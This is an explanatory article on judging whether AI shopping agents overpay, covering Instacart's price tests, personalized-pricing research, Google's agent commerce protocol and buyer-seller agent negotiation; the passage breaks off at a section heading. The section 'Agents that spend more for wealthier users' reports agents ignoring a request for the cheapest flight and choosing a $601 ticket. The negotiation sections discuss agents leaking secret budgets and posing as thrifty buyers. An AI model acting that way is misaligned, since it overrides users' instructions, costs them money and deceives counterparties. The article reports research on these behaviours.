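| | Check on the day of purchase | Check the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $29.99 | $29.99 |
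| Walmart's price (the benchmark) | $25.47 | $29.99 |
| Measured gap | $4.52 | $0 |
| Overpayment | $4.52 | $4.52 |
| Benchmark error | $0 | -$4.52 |

On the first day, the user would see that the agent had paid 18% more than necessary. A day later, the same check on the same purchase would show no overpayment. Any price rise at Walmart would have this effect, but if the state's account is correct, Walmart's price rose because another shop had complained that it was too low.

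If an agent bought the trousers on the second day, its overpayment would be zero, because the $25.47 price was no longer available. The user would still have paid $4.52 more than the previous day's price, but a better agent could not have avoided that.

A price history for both shops would show Walmart's price going up and Amazon charging the same amount soon afterward. That pattern alone isn't evidence of an agreement, because Levi's might have raised its wholesale price, or Walmart might have ended a sale and Amazon's software might have matched the new price. The state's case relies on emails, which a shopper would never see.

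Checking more shops doesn't necessarily help, because some shops automatically match one another's prices. If four shops all charge $29.99 because each copies the lowest of the others, the user has found only one independent price. A shop that sets its prices without watching Amazon would be a better benchmark, but outsiders can't easily tell which shops those are.

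## The Instacart price tests: different prices at the same moment

A user can also check a purchase by asking another customer what the same shop would charge them right now. This avoids errors from timing, but the shop may charge the two customers different prices. In September 2025, volunteers looked up the same box of Wheat Thins at the same Seattle Safeway through the grocery delivery service Instacart. Some saw $3.99 and others $4.89.

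If an agent had bought the crackers for $4.89, that may have been the only price Instacart would give its user. A user who heard about the $3.99 price might still conclude that the agent had wasted 90 cents.

### How the volunteers compared prices

Consumer Reports ran the investigation with More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization, and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the three groups recruited participants by emailing Consumer Reports members who had helped with earlier research, and through social media and More Perfect Union's membership.

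Four of the five tests took place on video calls of about an hour. Researchers helped everyone on a call choose the same store and add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. In the Safeway tests, the volunteers selected store pickup so delivery costs would not affect the prices. At the end of each call, the volunteers took screenshots and left without buying anything. For the fifth test, a smaller group sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., and shopped on their own devices. Their results were similar to those from the calls, which suggests that the volunteers' locations did not cause the price differences.

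The investigators used the results of only 193 of the 437 people who submitted prices. Many of the others had missed an item, chosen the wrong store or picked the wrong size. Leaving them out was sensible, since a larger box of cereal would have looked like the same box at a higher price.

About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For items with more than one price, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. Total bills differed less, partly because a shopper who paid more for one item could pay less for another. One volunteer had the cheapest basket at a store but the highest price there for peanut butter and carrots.

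| Store | Lowest published total | Highest published total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. The investigators did not include these results in their main figures.

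Some volunteers also saw different discounts on an item with the same sale price. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway could buy a box of saltines for $3.99, but Instacart showed some of them an original price of $5.93 and others $6.69. An agent that relied on the original price would report a saving of $1.94 to one user and $2.70 to another for the same purchase.

### Random groups or personal data

The investigation provides strong evidence that Instacart showed people different prices at the same time. The volunteers were looking at the same products at the same store, and Instacart confirmed that it was running price tests.

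The investigation is much weaker evidence about how Instacart decided who saw which price. The investigators checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted what a volunteer would pay, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. But they averaged fewer than 40 usable results per store, and they did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. Instacart could also have used information that the volunteers never gave the investigators, such as their recent searches.

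At each store, most volunteers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices on every item. This pattern would appear whether a company assigned people to groups at random or sorted them by their data.

Instacart maintains that the assignment was random and that neither it nor its retail partners use personal, demographic or individual behavioral data to set item prices. Some customers temporarily saw a price slightly above the pre-test price, and others slightly below. Instacart told the investigators that only 10 retail partners ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. It added that food brands may use behavioral data to decide on discounts, so the final price could still depend on the customer's data.

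The investigators were skeptical. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, notes that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing software company Instacart bought in 2022, refer to customers' purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open, which is reasonable, since a patent can cover methods a company never uses. Random assignment is probably the better explanation for these tests, given Instacart's explicit denial and the lack of any clear link to the volunteers' characteristics.

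Instacart's claim that retailers set the prices was not true for Target. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged taking Target's public prices, adding a markup to cover its own costs, and testing different markups.

### The $1,200 estimate

The investigators estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. They started with Instacart's estimate of grocery spending, $363 per person per month, which comes to $17,424 a year for four people. They multiplied this by 7%, their figure for the average difference in basket totals, to get about $1,220. The totals in the table give an average difference closer to 6%, though the published lists for the two Washington stores may be incomplete.

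The $1,200 is roughly how much more a household would spend if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. The investigators sometimes describe it as extra spending by a household exposed to average price differences, which is misleading because a household that moved between groups would pay the higher prices on some trips and the lower prices on others.

In Ohio, about 63% of the volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. As a rough estimate, the average was about 2% above the lowest total, which would come to roughly $350 a year at the same level of spending. Even this compares the average shopper with one who saw the lowest total. Without the tests, everyone might have paid a price somewhere in between.

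Instacart called the $1,200 claim "completely wrong", arguing that the investigators had projected a full year of identical results from a short test of an unusual basket. The criticism of the yearly projection is fair. But Instacart had advertised to retailers that the price changes were "negligible" to shoppers, and a $9.59 difference on a $114 basket matters to someone on a tight budget.

Gardner and Gedye told the working group that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but in the original report that figure is only for the Seattle store. In Saint Paul, about a quarter of the volunteers got the lowest total. The 92% figure is also compatible with Instacart's claim that most people saw the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the other 38% were getting a discount.

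### What Instacart stopped

Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the investigators published their findings. The tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart promised that customers buying the same items at the same time from the same store location would now see the same prices.

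The promise covers item prices but not discounts. Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Retailers can also charge different prices at different branches. If Instacart keeps its promise, another customer's item price at the same branch should now be a good benchmark, but the amount on that customer's receipt may not be, because it could include a promotion.

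### Why one shopper can't detect a price test

A shopper normally sees only one price and can't tell whether it is high or low. Suppose an agent pays $4.89 for the crackers and the user searches for them again an hour later. If the price is still $4.89, there may be no test, or the shop may keep each account in the same group. If it has dropped to $3.99, the shop may have moved the account to another group, or it may have cut the price for everyone.

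Opening a private browser window doesn't solve the problem. The shop won't see the user's login or browsing history, so it may treat them as a new customer and offer an introductory discount that someone with an account may not be able to get.

Asking a friend to look at the same moment is better, but they could easily miss the difference. In Seattle, 8% of the volunteers saw $3.99 for the crackers, 8% saw $4.31, 22% saw $4.69 and 62% saw $4.89. The chance that two people picked at random from such a crowd see the same price is:

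0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62² ≈ 0.45

So the friend would see the same price as the user almost half the time. The user would need to ask 36 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who was shown the $3.99 price. Lindsay Owens, who heads Groundwork Collaborative, told a Senate subcommittee that such comparisons are hard even for experienced researchers and almost impossible for ordinary consumers (Owens (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*).

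If the friend does see $3.99, the result is still ambiguous. Suppose Instacart had tied the $4.89 price to the user's account and no other shop was cheaper. The counterfactual price is then also $4.89, and the gap is entirely benchmark error:

4.89 - 3.99 = (4.89 - 4.89) + (4.89 - 3.99)

0.90 = 0 + 0.90

If Instacart instead drew a new price for each visit, the user might have gotten $3.99 by reloading the page, and some or all of the 90 cents could count as overpayment. The investigation doesn't show which method Instacart used, because each volunteer recorded prices only once.

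A company whose agent shops for thousands of people could, with their permission, compare the prices that the same shop quotes them for the same item at the same moment. It could then warn those who were quoted a high price before they pay. This would work best for popular products, since few users will be looking at an obscure one at any given time.

### Earlier measurements of personalized prices

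Researchers were using crowds to compare online prices more than a decade before the Instacart investigation. Mikians and colleagues collected prices from 340 people through a browser extension for *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013). They then checked the most suspicious shops from several locations and with different browser settings. At several shops, the price of the same product varied by 10% to 30%, and the researchers could not explain the differences by currency, shipping or tax.

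Hannak and colleagues dealt more directly with chance differences in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They compared the results that about 300 real users saw on 16 shopping and travel sites with those that clean browsers saw for the same searches. They also ran two identical clean browsers at the same time. Differences between those two could not come from personal data, so the researchers used them to measure how much results varied by chance. They found personalization on nine of the sites, including changes to prices and to the order of results.

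The same approach would have helped with Instacart. If two identical new accounts got different prices about as often as two volunteers did, random assignment would be enough to explain the results. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as an account's purchase history, and see whether the prices changed. A price test adds random differences that can hide the effect of personal data unless the researchers use many accounts.

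Company records would be more conclusive. On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Walmart and three airlines, to explain how they set prices. It wants to know whether loyalty programs or personal data cause prices to vary from person to person (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to respond (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The FTC's study is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

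### Who gains from personalized prices

Personalized pricing doesn't necessarily make most people pay more. The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment that the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran at ZipRecruiter, which sells recruiting services to businesses. They offered new customers randomly chosen prices, used the results to predict how much different customers would pay, and then tested personalized prices on other customers.

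*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) summarizes their estimates. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. They reduced total consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, by 23%, although more than 60% of customers were offered a lower price.

These results are compatible because the customers who lost could lose more than the others gained. If six of ten buyers pay $5 less and the other four pay $15 more, most are better off, but the group pays $30 more in total.

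The experiment shows why paying more than someone else does not always mean being overcharged. Suppose a shop would charge everyone $100 if it had to set a single price, but with personalized prices it charges one customer $70 and another $85. The second customer pays $15 more than the first but $15 less than under a single price. If the second customer complains and the shop returns to a single price, both will pay more. A third customer, charged $130, has a much better complaint because they would pay less under a single price. Comparing prices with the first customer's $70 can't separate these two cases, because both customers paid more than $70 and nobody observes the single price the shop would have set.

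These percentages may not apply to groceries. Dubé and Misra studied one company with business customers, while supermarkets sell to households and usually have nearby competitors. They also used the most profitable single price as their baseline. A company that had been charging less than that could raise the price for most customers even if the 60% figure is correct.

The FTC interprets the research as showing that personalized pricing is likely to increase profits, while some consumers gain and others lose. It adds that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. One of the studies it cites found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can.

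A shop can use what it learns from a random price test after the test is over. Suppose a supermarket learns from a test that it would earn more by charging $4.89 for crackers than $4.69, so it raises the price for everyone. Two customers who compare prices the next week will find no difference, although both are paying 20 cents more because of the test. Instacart argues that such tests help retailers decide where to lower prices. But it advertised the Eversight software as a way to increase sales by 1% to 3% and the profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%, so a retailer would also have a reason to use it to find prices it could raise.

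### Disclosure rules and bans

If a shop told buyers when it had used their personal data to set a price, they would know that another customer's price, or one from a price tracker, might not have been available to them. That would help them choose a benchmark, but they would still need a comparison price to work out whether they had overpaid.

Under the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a business should disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for this, and the types of data it used. The proposal covers products for which people reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough. A shop might have to explain that it used the customer's earlier purchases through the same account to estimate how much they would pay. One of the FTC's examples of a potential violation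 is a grocery chain that charges more to deliver milk because its data show several children in the household, without adequately disclosing this.

The FTC published the proposal for public comment on August 19, 2026. It was still a proposal when the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for a briefing on September 9, and it is unclear whether the agency has since adopted a final version. A final statement would explain how the FTC intends to apply the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but it would not be binding, and the agency would still have to prove a violation in each case.

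New York already requires businesses that use personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", according to EPIC's *Surveillance Pricing*. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that this helps shoppers much, because the notice doesn't show which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. Shoppers may also never see the notice. In January 2026, New York's attorney general complained that Instacart had put its pricing disclosures on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

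Other laws restrict the practice itself. In July 2026, New Jersey banned retailers from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials, according to Owens. Maryland and Connecticut have also enacted limits. New York's legislature passed a broader ban in June and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). It is unclear whether she has signed it. The New York City Council has approved its own ban (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

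A ban could make price checks more reliable by removing one reason for customers' prices to differ. But a rule that applies only to personal data might not cover a test like Instacart's, if the company really did assign people at random. The notices might not cover it either. A shopper charged $4.89 by chance would not be told about the $3.99 price, because the shop had not used their data to set the price.

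Neither the FTC's proposal nor New York's notice requires a shop to reveal what other customers paid, and New Jersey's ban restricts how shops set prices. The range of prices the shop was offering at the time would be more useful for a price check. A receipt could state, for example, that customers at that store paid between $3.99 and $4.89 for the crackers that hour, and that most paid $4.89. The user would then know that the agent had paid the usual price and that some people had paid less.

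Shops have a commercial reason not to volunteer this. Xie describes a 2010 experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently bought an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the company's most valuable customers.

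## Google's shopping protocol and prices quoted to AI agents

The Instacart volunteers could open the same listing and compare the prices they saw. But when a shop makes an offer through an AI assistant, a second person may have no page to look up.

On January 11, 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that AI agents can use to search a shop's catalog, fill a cart and check out. Shops that support it don't have to build a separate connection for each company's agent. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. On the same day, Google announced Direct Offers, an advertising pilot in which shops offer discounts to some users of AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search.

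### The dispute over Direct Offers

In *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, Srinivasan (2026) describes a shopper who asks AI Mode for a stylish, easy-to-clean rug for a dining room where they often host dinner parties. A rug retailer has already entered a discount, such as 20% off, in its advertising settings. If Google's software determines that the offer is relevant, it shows the shopper the discount as a "Sponsored deal". CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered ‘Direct Offers’ for retailers* says the software bases this decision on signals from the shopper's conversation and clicks. Two people looking at the same rug at the same moment could therefore get different prices.

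Lindsay Owens, whose think tank helped expose the Instacart tests, attacked the plans on the day of the announcement. According to Storyboard18, she wrote that Google's "personalized upselling" meant analyzing people's chat data and "using it to overcharge you". She also objected to the planned new-member discounts and loyalty offers.

Google called the claims inaccurate. It said it bans merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, that "upselling" only means showing premium products, and that Direct Offers "cannot be used to raise prices". A spokesperson added that Business Agent, a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions on a retailer's behalf, cannot change prices based on a user's data.

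Some privacy advocates also thought the alarm was premature. In *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws* (Swant, 2026), Megan Gray, a former FTC attorney and a critic of Google's ad labels, said that "upselling is not the same thing as surveillance pricing". But Swant points out that Google didn't explain what data determines who gets an offer. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Google's chief executive with a similar concern, that Google and its retail partners could exploit sensitive data to get people to pay more.

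### Private discounts and the public price

Google replied that the price in an offer cannot be higher than the price on the retailer's own site. But the retailer also sets the price on its site and can raise it.

Suppose ten people want a rug. Four would pay up to $250 and six would pay up to $200. If the retailer has to charge everyone the same price, it takes in the most, $2,000, by charging $200. With private offers, it can raise the public price to $250, give a $50 discount to the six who wouldn't otherwise buy, and take in $2,200. Four people then pay $50 more than they would at a single price, although every offer lowered a price and nobody paid more than the price on the retailer's site.

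Private offers can also help buyers. Suppose four people would pay $250 for a rug and only two others would buy one, for up to $150 each. The seller's best single price is now $250, so those two go without. A private $100 discount lets them buy a rug, and the other four still pay $250.

Google's rule allows both outcomes. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what the public price would have been without the offers. It is unclear whether any retailer has raised its public prices for this reason.

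In the first case, a user whose agent gets the private offer pays $200 and sees a public price of $250. If nobody sells the rug for less, the measured gap is entirely benchmark error:

200 - 250 = (200 - 200) + (200 - 250)

-50 = 0 - 50

The agent did get the lowest price, but the user's $50 saving is measured against a public price that would not exist without the discounts. If most buyers get a discount, the public price is little better as a benchmark than an inflated list price. It would help to know what share of buyers pay the full public price, but only the retailer has that figure.

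Like the Instacart shoppers, a user who pays $250 for the rug and hears that someone else got it for $200 in AI Mode cannot tell whether the lower price was ever available to them.

### How the pilot has grown

Direct Offers began with discounts. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (May 2026) lists Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal among the brands that had used Direct Offers, and announces that brands could also upload giveaways and local coupons. Google also added checkout for shops that use its protocol, and planned to include offers from travel companies such as Booking and Expedia.

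The same update lets Google's Gemini model assemble a bundle of products for a particular search. According to *Direct Offers*, Google's page for advertisers, a brand supplies the eligible products and sets limits, and Gemini "constructs a customized deal". If nobody else gets the same combination, a shopper has no bundle price to compare it with. They can add up the separate prices, but as with the printer and ink, the result depends on which items they wanted. Advertisers can also limit how much they spend on offers, so a shopper's price might depend on how many discounts the brand has already given.

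In October, Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* that Google was testing a new format for showing targeted promotions to "high-intent shoppers" in AI Mode. Google also extended a loyalty-matching feature to AI Mode and Gemini that month (Schwartz (2026), *Google Merchant Center Loyalty Customer Match Expands To AI Mode & More Regions*). In November, it brought the protocol's checkout to Canada (Osmundson (2026), *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*).

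The protocol has spread beyond its original partners. In a September presentation, Handa (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, DoorDash and Marriott among the protocol's supporters and describes extensions for food ordering and lodging. However, a company can support the protocol without opening its own shop to every agent.

Assistants are also making some discounts easier to find. Google, ChatGPT and others now include coupon codes in their answers, according to *Google, ChatGPT & Others With Coupon Codes Directly In The AI Answers* (Schwartz, 2026). Unlike a private offer, a code that works for everyone is a good benchmark for the price an agent paid.

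### What an agent can tell a shop

A shop that uses the protocol can receive information about the buyer before it returns a price. All the items in this table are optional, and Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability* describes what the shop may do with each.

| Information | Example | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Postal code | Choosing the market and currency |
| Intent | "looking for a gift under $50" | Relevance, recommendations and personalization |
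| Eligibility claim | Membership of a loyalty program | Member prices and members-only products |
| Preferred payment | A particular digital wallet | Choosing which payment option to show first |

The documentation doesn't list pricing as a use of the buyer's intent, although "personalization" could include it. Even without changing any prices, a shop that learns the budget is $50 could list a $49 gift first and a $30 one further down.

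The protocol allows prices to depend on eligibility claims. In one example from the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Loyalty Extension*, a $10 T-shirt costs $8.50 for members of the shop's club. The agent only has to claim membership to see the member price, and the shop verifies the claim by the time the buyer checks out. If the shop can't verify it, the buyer can still buy the shirt for $10.

A catalog price is weak evidence of what a user could have paid. According to the documentation, catalog responses can be specific to one session and are not commitments, and the checkout price is the one that applies. An agent that saves only the catalog price may leave its user comparing the purchase with a price nobody could have paid.

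The checkout record needs checking too. The T-shirt buyer also gets free shipping, worth $1.99. The sample record lists shipping at $0 but still subtracts the $1.99, for a total of $6.51, so it seems to count the free shipping twice.

### Quotes that nobody can repeat

Suppose a user needs a desk lamp by tonight. Their agent mentions the deadline to a shop's sales agent, gets a quote of $85 and bargains it down to $80. The next day the user asks about the same lamp, without mentioning one, and the shop quotes $70.

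The $10 difference might be due to the deadline, the user's account, a price cut overnight, or chance, since AI models can respond differently to the same request. Rerunning the negotiation wouldn't show the cause, because the shop may have a record of the first conversation and the user already owns a lamp.

The counterfactual price is also harder to determine when prices are negotiable. Suppose the shop's software would have accepted $66 that evening from a buyer who threatened to leave. The agent, which paid $80, then overpaid by at least $14. But only the shop knows it would have accepted $66, and perhaps no customer has ever paid that price.

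An agent could test whether revealing the user's intent, such as a deadline, affects the price by making two requests at the same time, one with the intent and one without. Hannak and colleagues used paired browsers in a similar way to study shopping sites. If the request without the deadline repeatedly gets a lower price, the agent should stop mentioning deadlines. However, the shop might recognize that both requests came from the same user, because the protocol also lets an agent's provider pass on the user's IP address.

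A log of what the agent disclosed and what the shop quoted would also help, because without one there may be no public record of the offer. Swant reported in January that it was unclear whether New York's disclosure law covers prices that agents exchange without a person seeing them.

### How agents reveal a user's budget

An agent can reveal how much its user would pay without mentioning a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones by talking with a seller's agent for up to four turns. They invented buyers who would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500.

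In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent got a description of the buyer but no budget. One description was of a consultant who travels often and wants reliable headphones with strong noise cancellation. In the other half, the agent got a maximum budget in dollars and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay, without access to the product catalog or the correct answer.

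| What the buyer's agent received | Average rise in the estimate for each extra $100 the buyer would pay |
|---|---|
| Personal description | $100 |
| Description without financial language | $85 |
| Personal description, with personal details later removed from the conversation | $93 |
| Secret budget | $21 |

With a personal description, the estimates followed the buyers' limits almost exactly on average, though individual guesses were off by an average of $48. The average error was $92 with a secret budget.

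The third row of the table suggests why the information is hard to hide. Removing the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation made little difference, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed what kind of buyer it was shopping for. An agent shopping for someone on a tight budget will take a $40 price difference into account, while one shopping for a wealthy traveler may not. Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence". They argue that telling the agent to be discreet won't prevent this, since the agent is doing what the user asked.

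The experiment may overstate how much real shoppers would reveal. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular spending limit, and real people's descriptions are unlikely to match their limits so closely. Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could learn but didn't test whether sellers would charge more as a result. But the experiment shows that a shop wouldn't need browsing history or a customer account to estimate a buyer's limit.

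The proposed remedies would change how the agent deals with sellers. For example, an intermediary could make the requests anonymous, or the agent could switch between buyer profiles. Either would make the service less personalized.

### Xie's model of two fair agents

A seller could use such an estimate to set a price and still promise to leave the buyer a fair share of the benefit. Xie models what happens when the buyer's agent has a fairness rule too.

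The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth mS to the buyer. Its rule is to leave the buyer a share η of that value, so it charges:

(1 - η)mS

The buyer's agent makes its own estimate of the value, mB, from different information. It insists on keeping a share σ for its user, so the most it will pay is:

(1 - σ)mB

They can trade only if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's cap:

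(1 - η)mS ≤ (1 - σ)mB

Suppose both agents follow the same rule, that the buyer should keep 20% of the value, so η and σ are both 0.2. The seller's agent estimates that a pair of headphones is worth $150 to the user, and the buyer's agent estimates $120. The seller's agent asks for 0.8 × $150 = $120, but the buyer's agent will pay at most 0.8 × $120 = $96, so there is no deal, even though neither agent is cheating.

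When the two shares are equal, they cancel out, so a deal requires only that the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. If each estimate is equally likely to be higher, about half of the possible deals fail. A seller that leaves the buyer a larger share can close some of those deals. In this example, it would have to leave the buyer 36% of its estimate to lower the price to $96.

The failed deal is a loss only if the headphones are worth more than $120 to the user. If they are worth $140, buying them for $120 would have left the user $20 better off, but if they are worth $110, the agent was right to refuse. As with an auto-buy order that never goes through, there is no receipt to check.

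Suppose the buyer's agent estimates the value at $160. Its cap is $128, so it accepts the $120 price. The seller provides proof that its software followed the rule and charged 80% of its $150 estimate. Another shop is selling the same headphones on the same terms for $95, the lowest price available, so the user has overpaid by $25 even though the proof is valid.

Proof that a seller followed a pricing rule therefore doesn't show that the price was good. It can rule out one kind of cheating, such as secretly charging 95% of the estimate, but not a wrong estimate or a cheaper seller elsewhere.

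Xie distinguishes this from evidence about the estimate itself. If the seller in the first example showed convincing data that the headphones were worth $150 to the user, the buyer's agent might raise its estimate to $150 and its cap to $120, which would let the deal go through. Such evidence is useful if the data is right, but a seller can also use it to justify a high price. Xie finds that sellers may sometimes provide too much verification because it helps them charge more.

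The model is purely theoretical, and its buyer can only accept the seller's offer or go without. In practice, a good agent would also check what other shops charge. That check would have caught the $95 offer whatever the two estimates were.

### Posing as a thrifty buyer

In a 2026 blog post, *Privacy and prices*, the economist Alvin Roth, who shared a Nobel prize for work on market design, suggested that buyers could respond by training a shopping agent to impersonate someone with a low willingness to pay. The suggestion was one sentence long, and Roth didn't test it.

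In Xie's model, acting thrifty could work for the agent. If it lowered the seller's estimate from $150 to $110, the price would fall from $120 to $88, which is below the $96 cap, so the agents would now make a deal.

Alavi and Nozari's results suggest that AI models can play such a role convincingly, but that the role might also affect what they buy. If the user is a frequent flyer, an agent playing a student on a tight budget may ask about cheap headphones and buy a pair that doesn't suit the user. The user could try having one agent choose the headphones from an honest description of the user's needs, and a second agent play the student when asking for the price of that exact pair.

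Sellers would probably adapt. If every agent claims to be short of money, sellers can no longer use thrifty behavior to identify buyers who have little money, and those buyers could lose the discounts they now get. Pretending to be short of money also won't help with prices that require proof, such as member discounts.

There may not be much to gain from it yet. Roth quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that personalized pricing is currently hard to find beyond isolated cases, though many researchers expect it to spread.

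### Agents that spend more for wealthier users

A user's own agent can also act on what it knows about their money. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 325,000 experiments on 13 AI models. The prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in cost came from what the agent recommended.

The researchers created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each agent recommended five options from a list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programs. The requests didn't mention income. A typical one was "I have a meeting in Chicago". Depending on the experiment, the agent could look up facts about the user, could read their emails, or had no information about them.

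Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The differences were largest for Claude Opus 4.8, which recommended wealthier users flights that cost $198 more and insurance that cost $284 a month more. On average, the flights agents recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those they recommended to users they knew nothing about, and the flights they recommended to poorer users cost $51 less.

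Some wealthy travelers prefer a better seat, so a difference in price isn't necessarily a mistake. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested requests for the cheapest option. Some agents still took the user's wealth into account. In one case, the user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without any personal data, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

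That $601 ticket was the wrong one to buy, but an after-the-fact price check might find no overpayment because nobody was selling the same seat for less.

Hiding financial information from the agents nearly eliminated the effect. For flights, differences of $92 to $198 fell to between -$1 and $17. Hiding other facts was less effective and sometimes widened the differences. When GPT-5.5 didn't have users' employment details, the difference in its insurance recommendations grew from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because it relied more on the financial details it still had.

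Limiting access to email could backfire too. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended wealthy users flights that cost $175 more when it could open only two emails, compared with $91 more when it could read the whole inbox. It usually opened the financial emails first, so the limit kept out messages that might have balanced them. Users who want to protect themselves should therefore block financial information rather than limit the number of emails.

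### How shopping agents could change market prices

If enough people use agents, shops may change their prices for everyone. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform sells two of them, and the third is available elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the platform's two products, and they pay too much attention to price or quality, whichever stands out more.

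The model includes two kinds of AI, and both can see all three products. An assistant recommends the best two for each shopper, who then chooses between them. An agent picks the best one, and the shopper approves the purchase.

By giving buyers more choice, an assistant can lower or raise the platform's prices, depending on which products the platform sells. When the platform sells the high- and low-quality products, the assistant brings in the middle-quality one as a competitor, and both of the platform's prices fall. When the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can cause both prices to rise.

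This happens because the seller of the middle product has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose an assistant shows a middle-quality laptop to 100 people. Of these, 60 see it beside a better laptop and would pay up to $600 for it. The other 40 see it beside a cheaper one and would pay only $350. Ignoring costs, the seller makes $36,000 by charging $600 and selling to the 60, or $35,000 by charging $350 and selling to everyone. So the seller keeps the price at $600, even though the assistant has shown the laptop to 40 more potential customers.

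Prices can rise for another reason when the agent, rather than the shopper, makes the choice. In the model, shoppers who compare products themselves may underestimate differences in quality, which limits how much the seller of a better product can charge. An agent takes the full difference into account, so that seller can charge more.

Guo and colleagues also find that an accurate assistant can leave some people worse off even when prices fall. Suppose a shopper used to buy the best laptop for $400, and it was worth $500 to them, so they gained $100. With an assistant, its price drops to $380, but the assistant also shows a middle-quality laptop for $310 that is worth $400 to them. Attracted by the lower price, the shopper buys the middle-quality laptop and gains only $90. The assistant correctly ranked the best laptop first, and the shopper would have gained $120 by buying it.

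These results come from a mathematical model, not from data on real shops. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper values quality and that it always acts in the shopper's interest, which the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* did not always do. Guo and colleagues find that either kind of AI can benefit both the platform and shoppers as a whole, depending on which products the platform sells.

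A price check on one purchase can't detect these changes. If agents cause every shop to charge $20 more for a laptop, the counterfactual price also rises by $20, so the measured overpayment is zero for an agent that finds the cheapest offer. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing prices in markets where agents are common with prices in similar markets where they are rare.

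## A flight and a hotel room: judging when the agent booked

An agent can find the lowest price on offer and still buy on the wrong day. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip six weeks ahead. The agent pays $320 for a nonstop flight and $600 for three nights in a hotel. The user can cancel the hotel booking for free until two days before arrival. A week later, the same flight costs $290 and the same stay costs $510.

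If nobody was selling the flight for less than $320 when the agent booked it, the $30 gap is entirely benchmark error:

320 - 290 = (320 - 320) + (320 - 290)

30 = 0 + 30

That result shows that the agent didn't miss a cheaper offer, but the agent may have had good reason to expect the fare to fall. To judge the timing, the user has to compare the $320 with the likely cost of waiting, given what the agent could have known that day. The room is different because the user can still get it for $510.

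### How airline fares move

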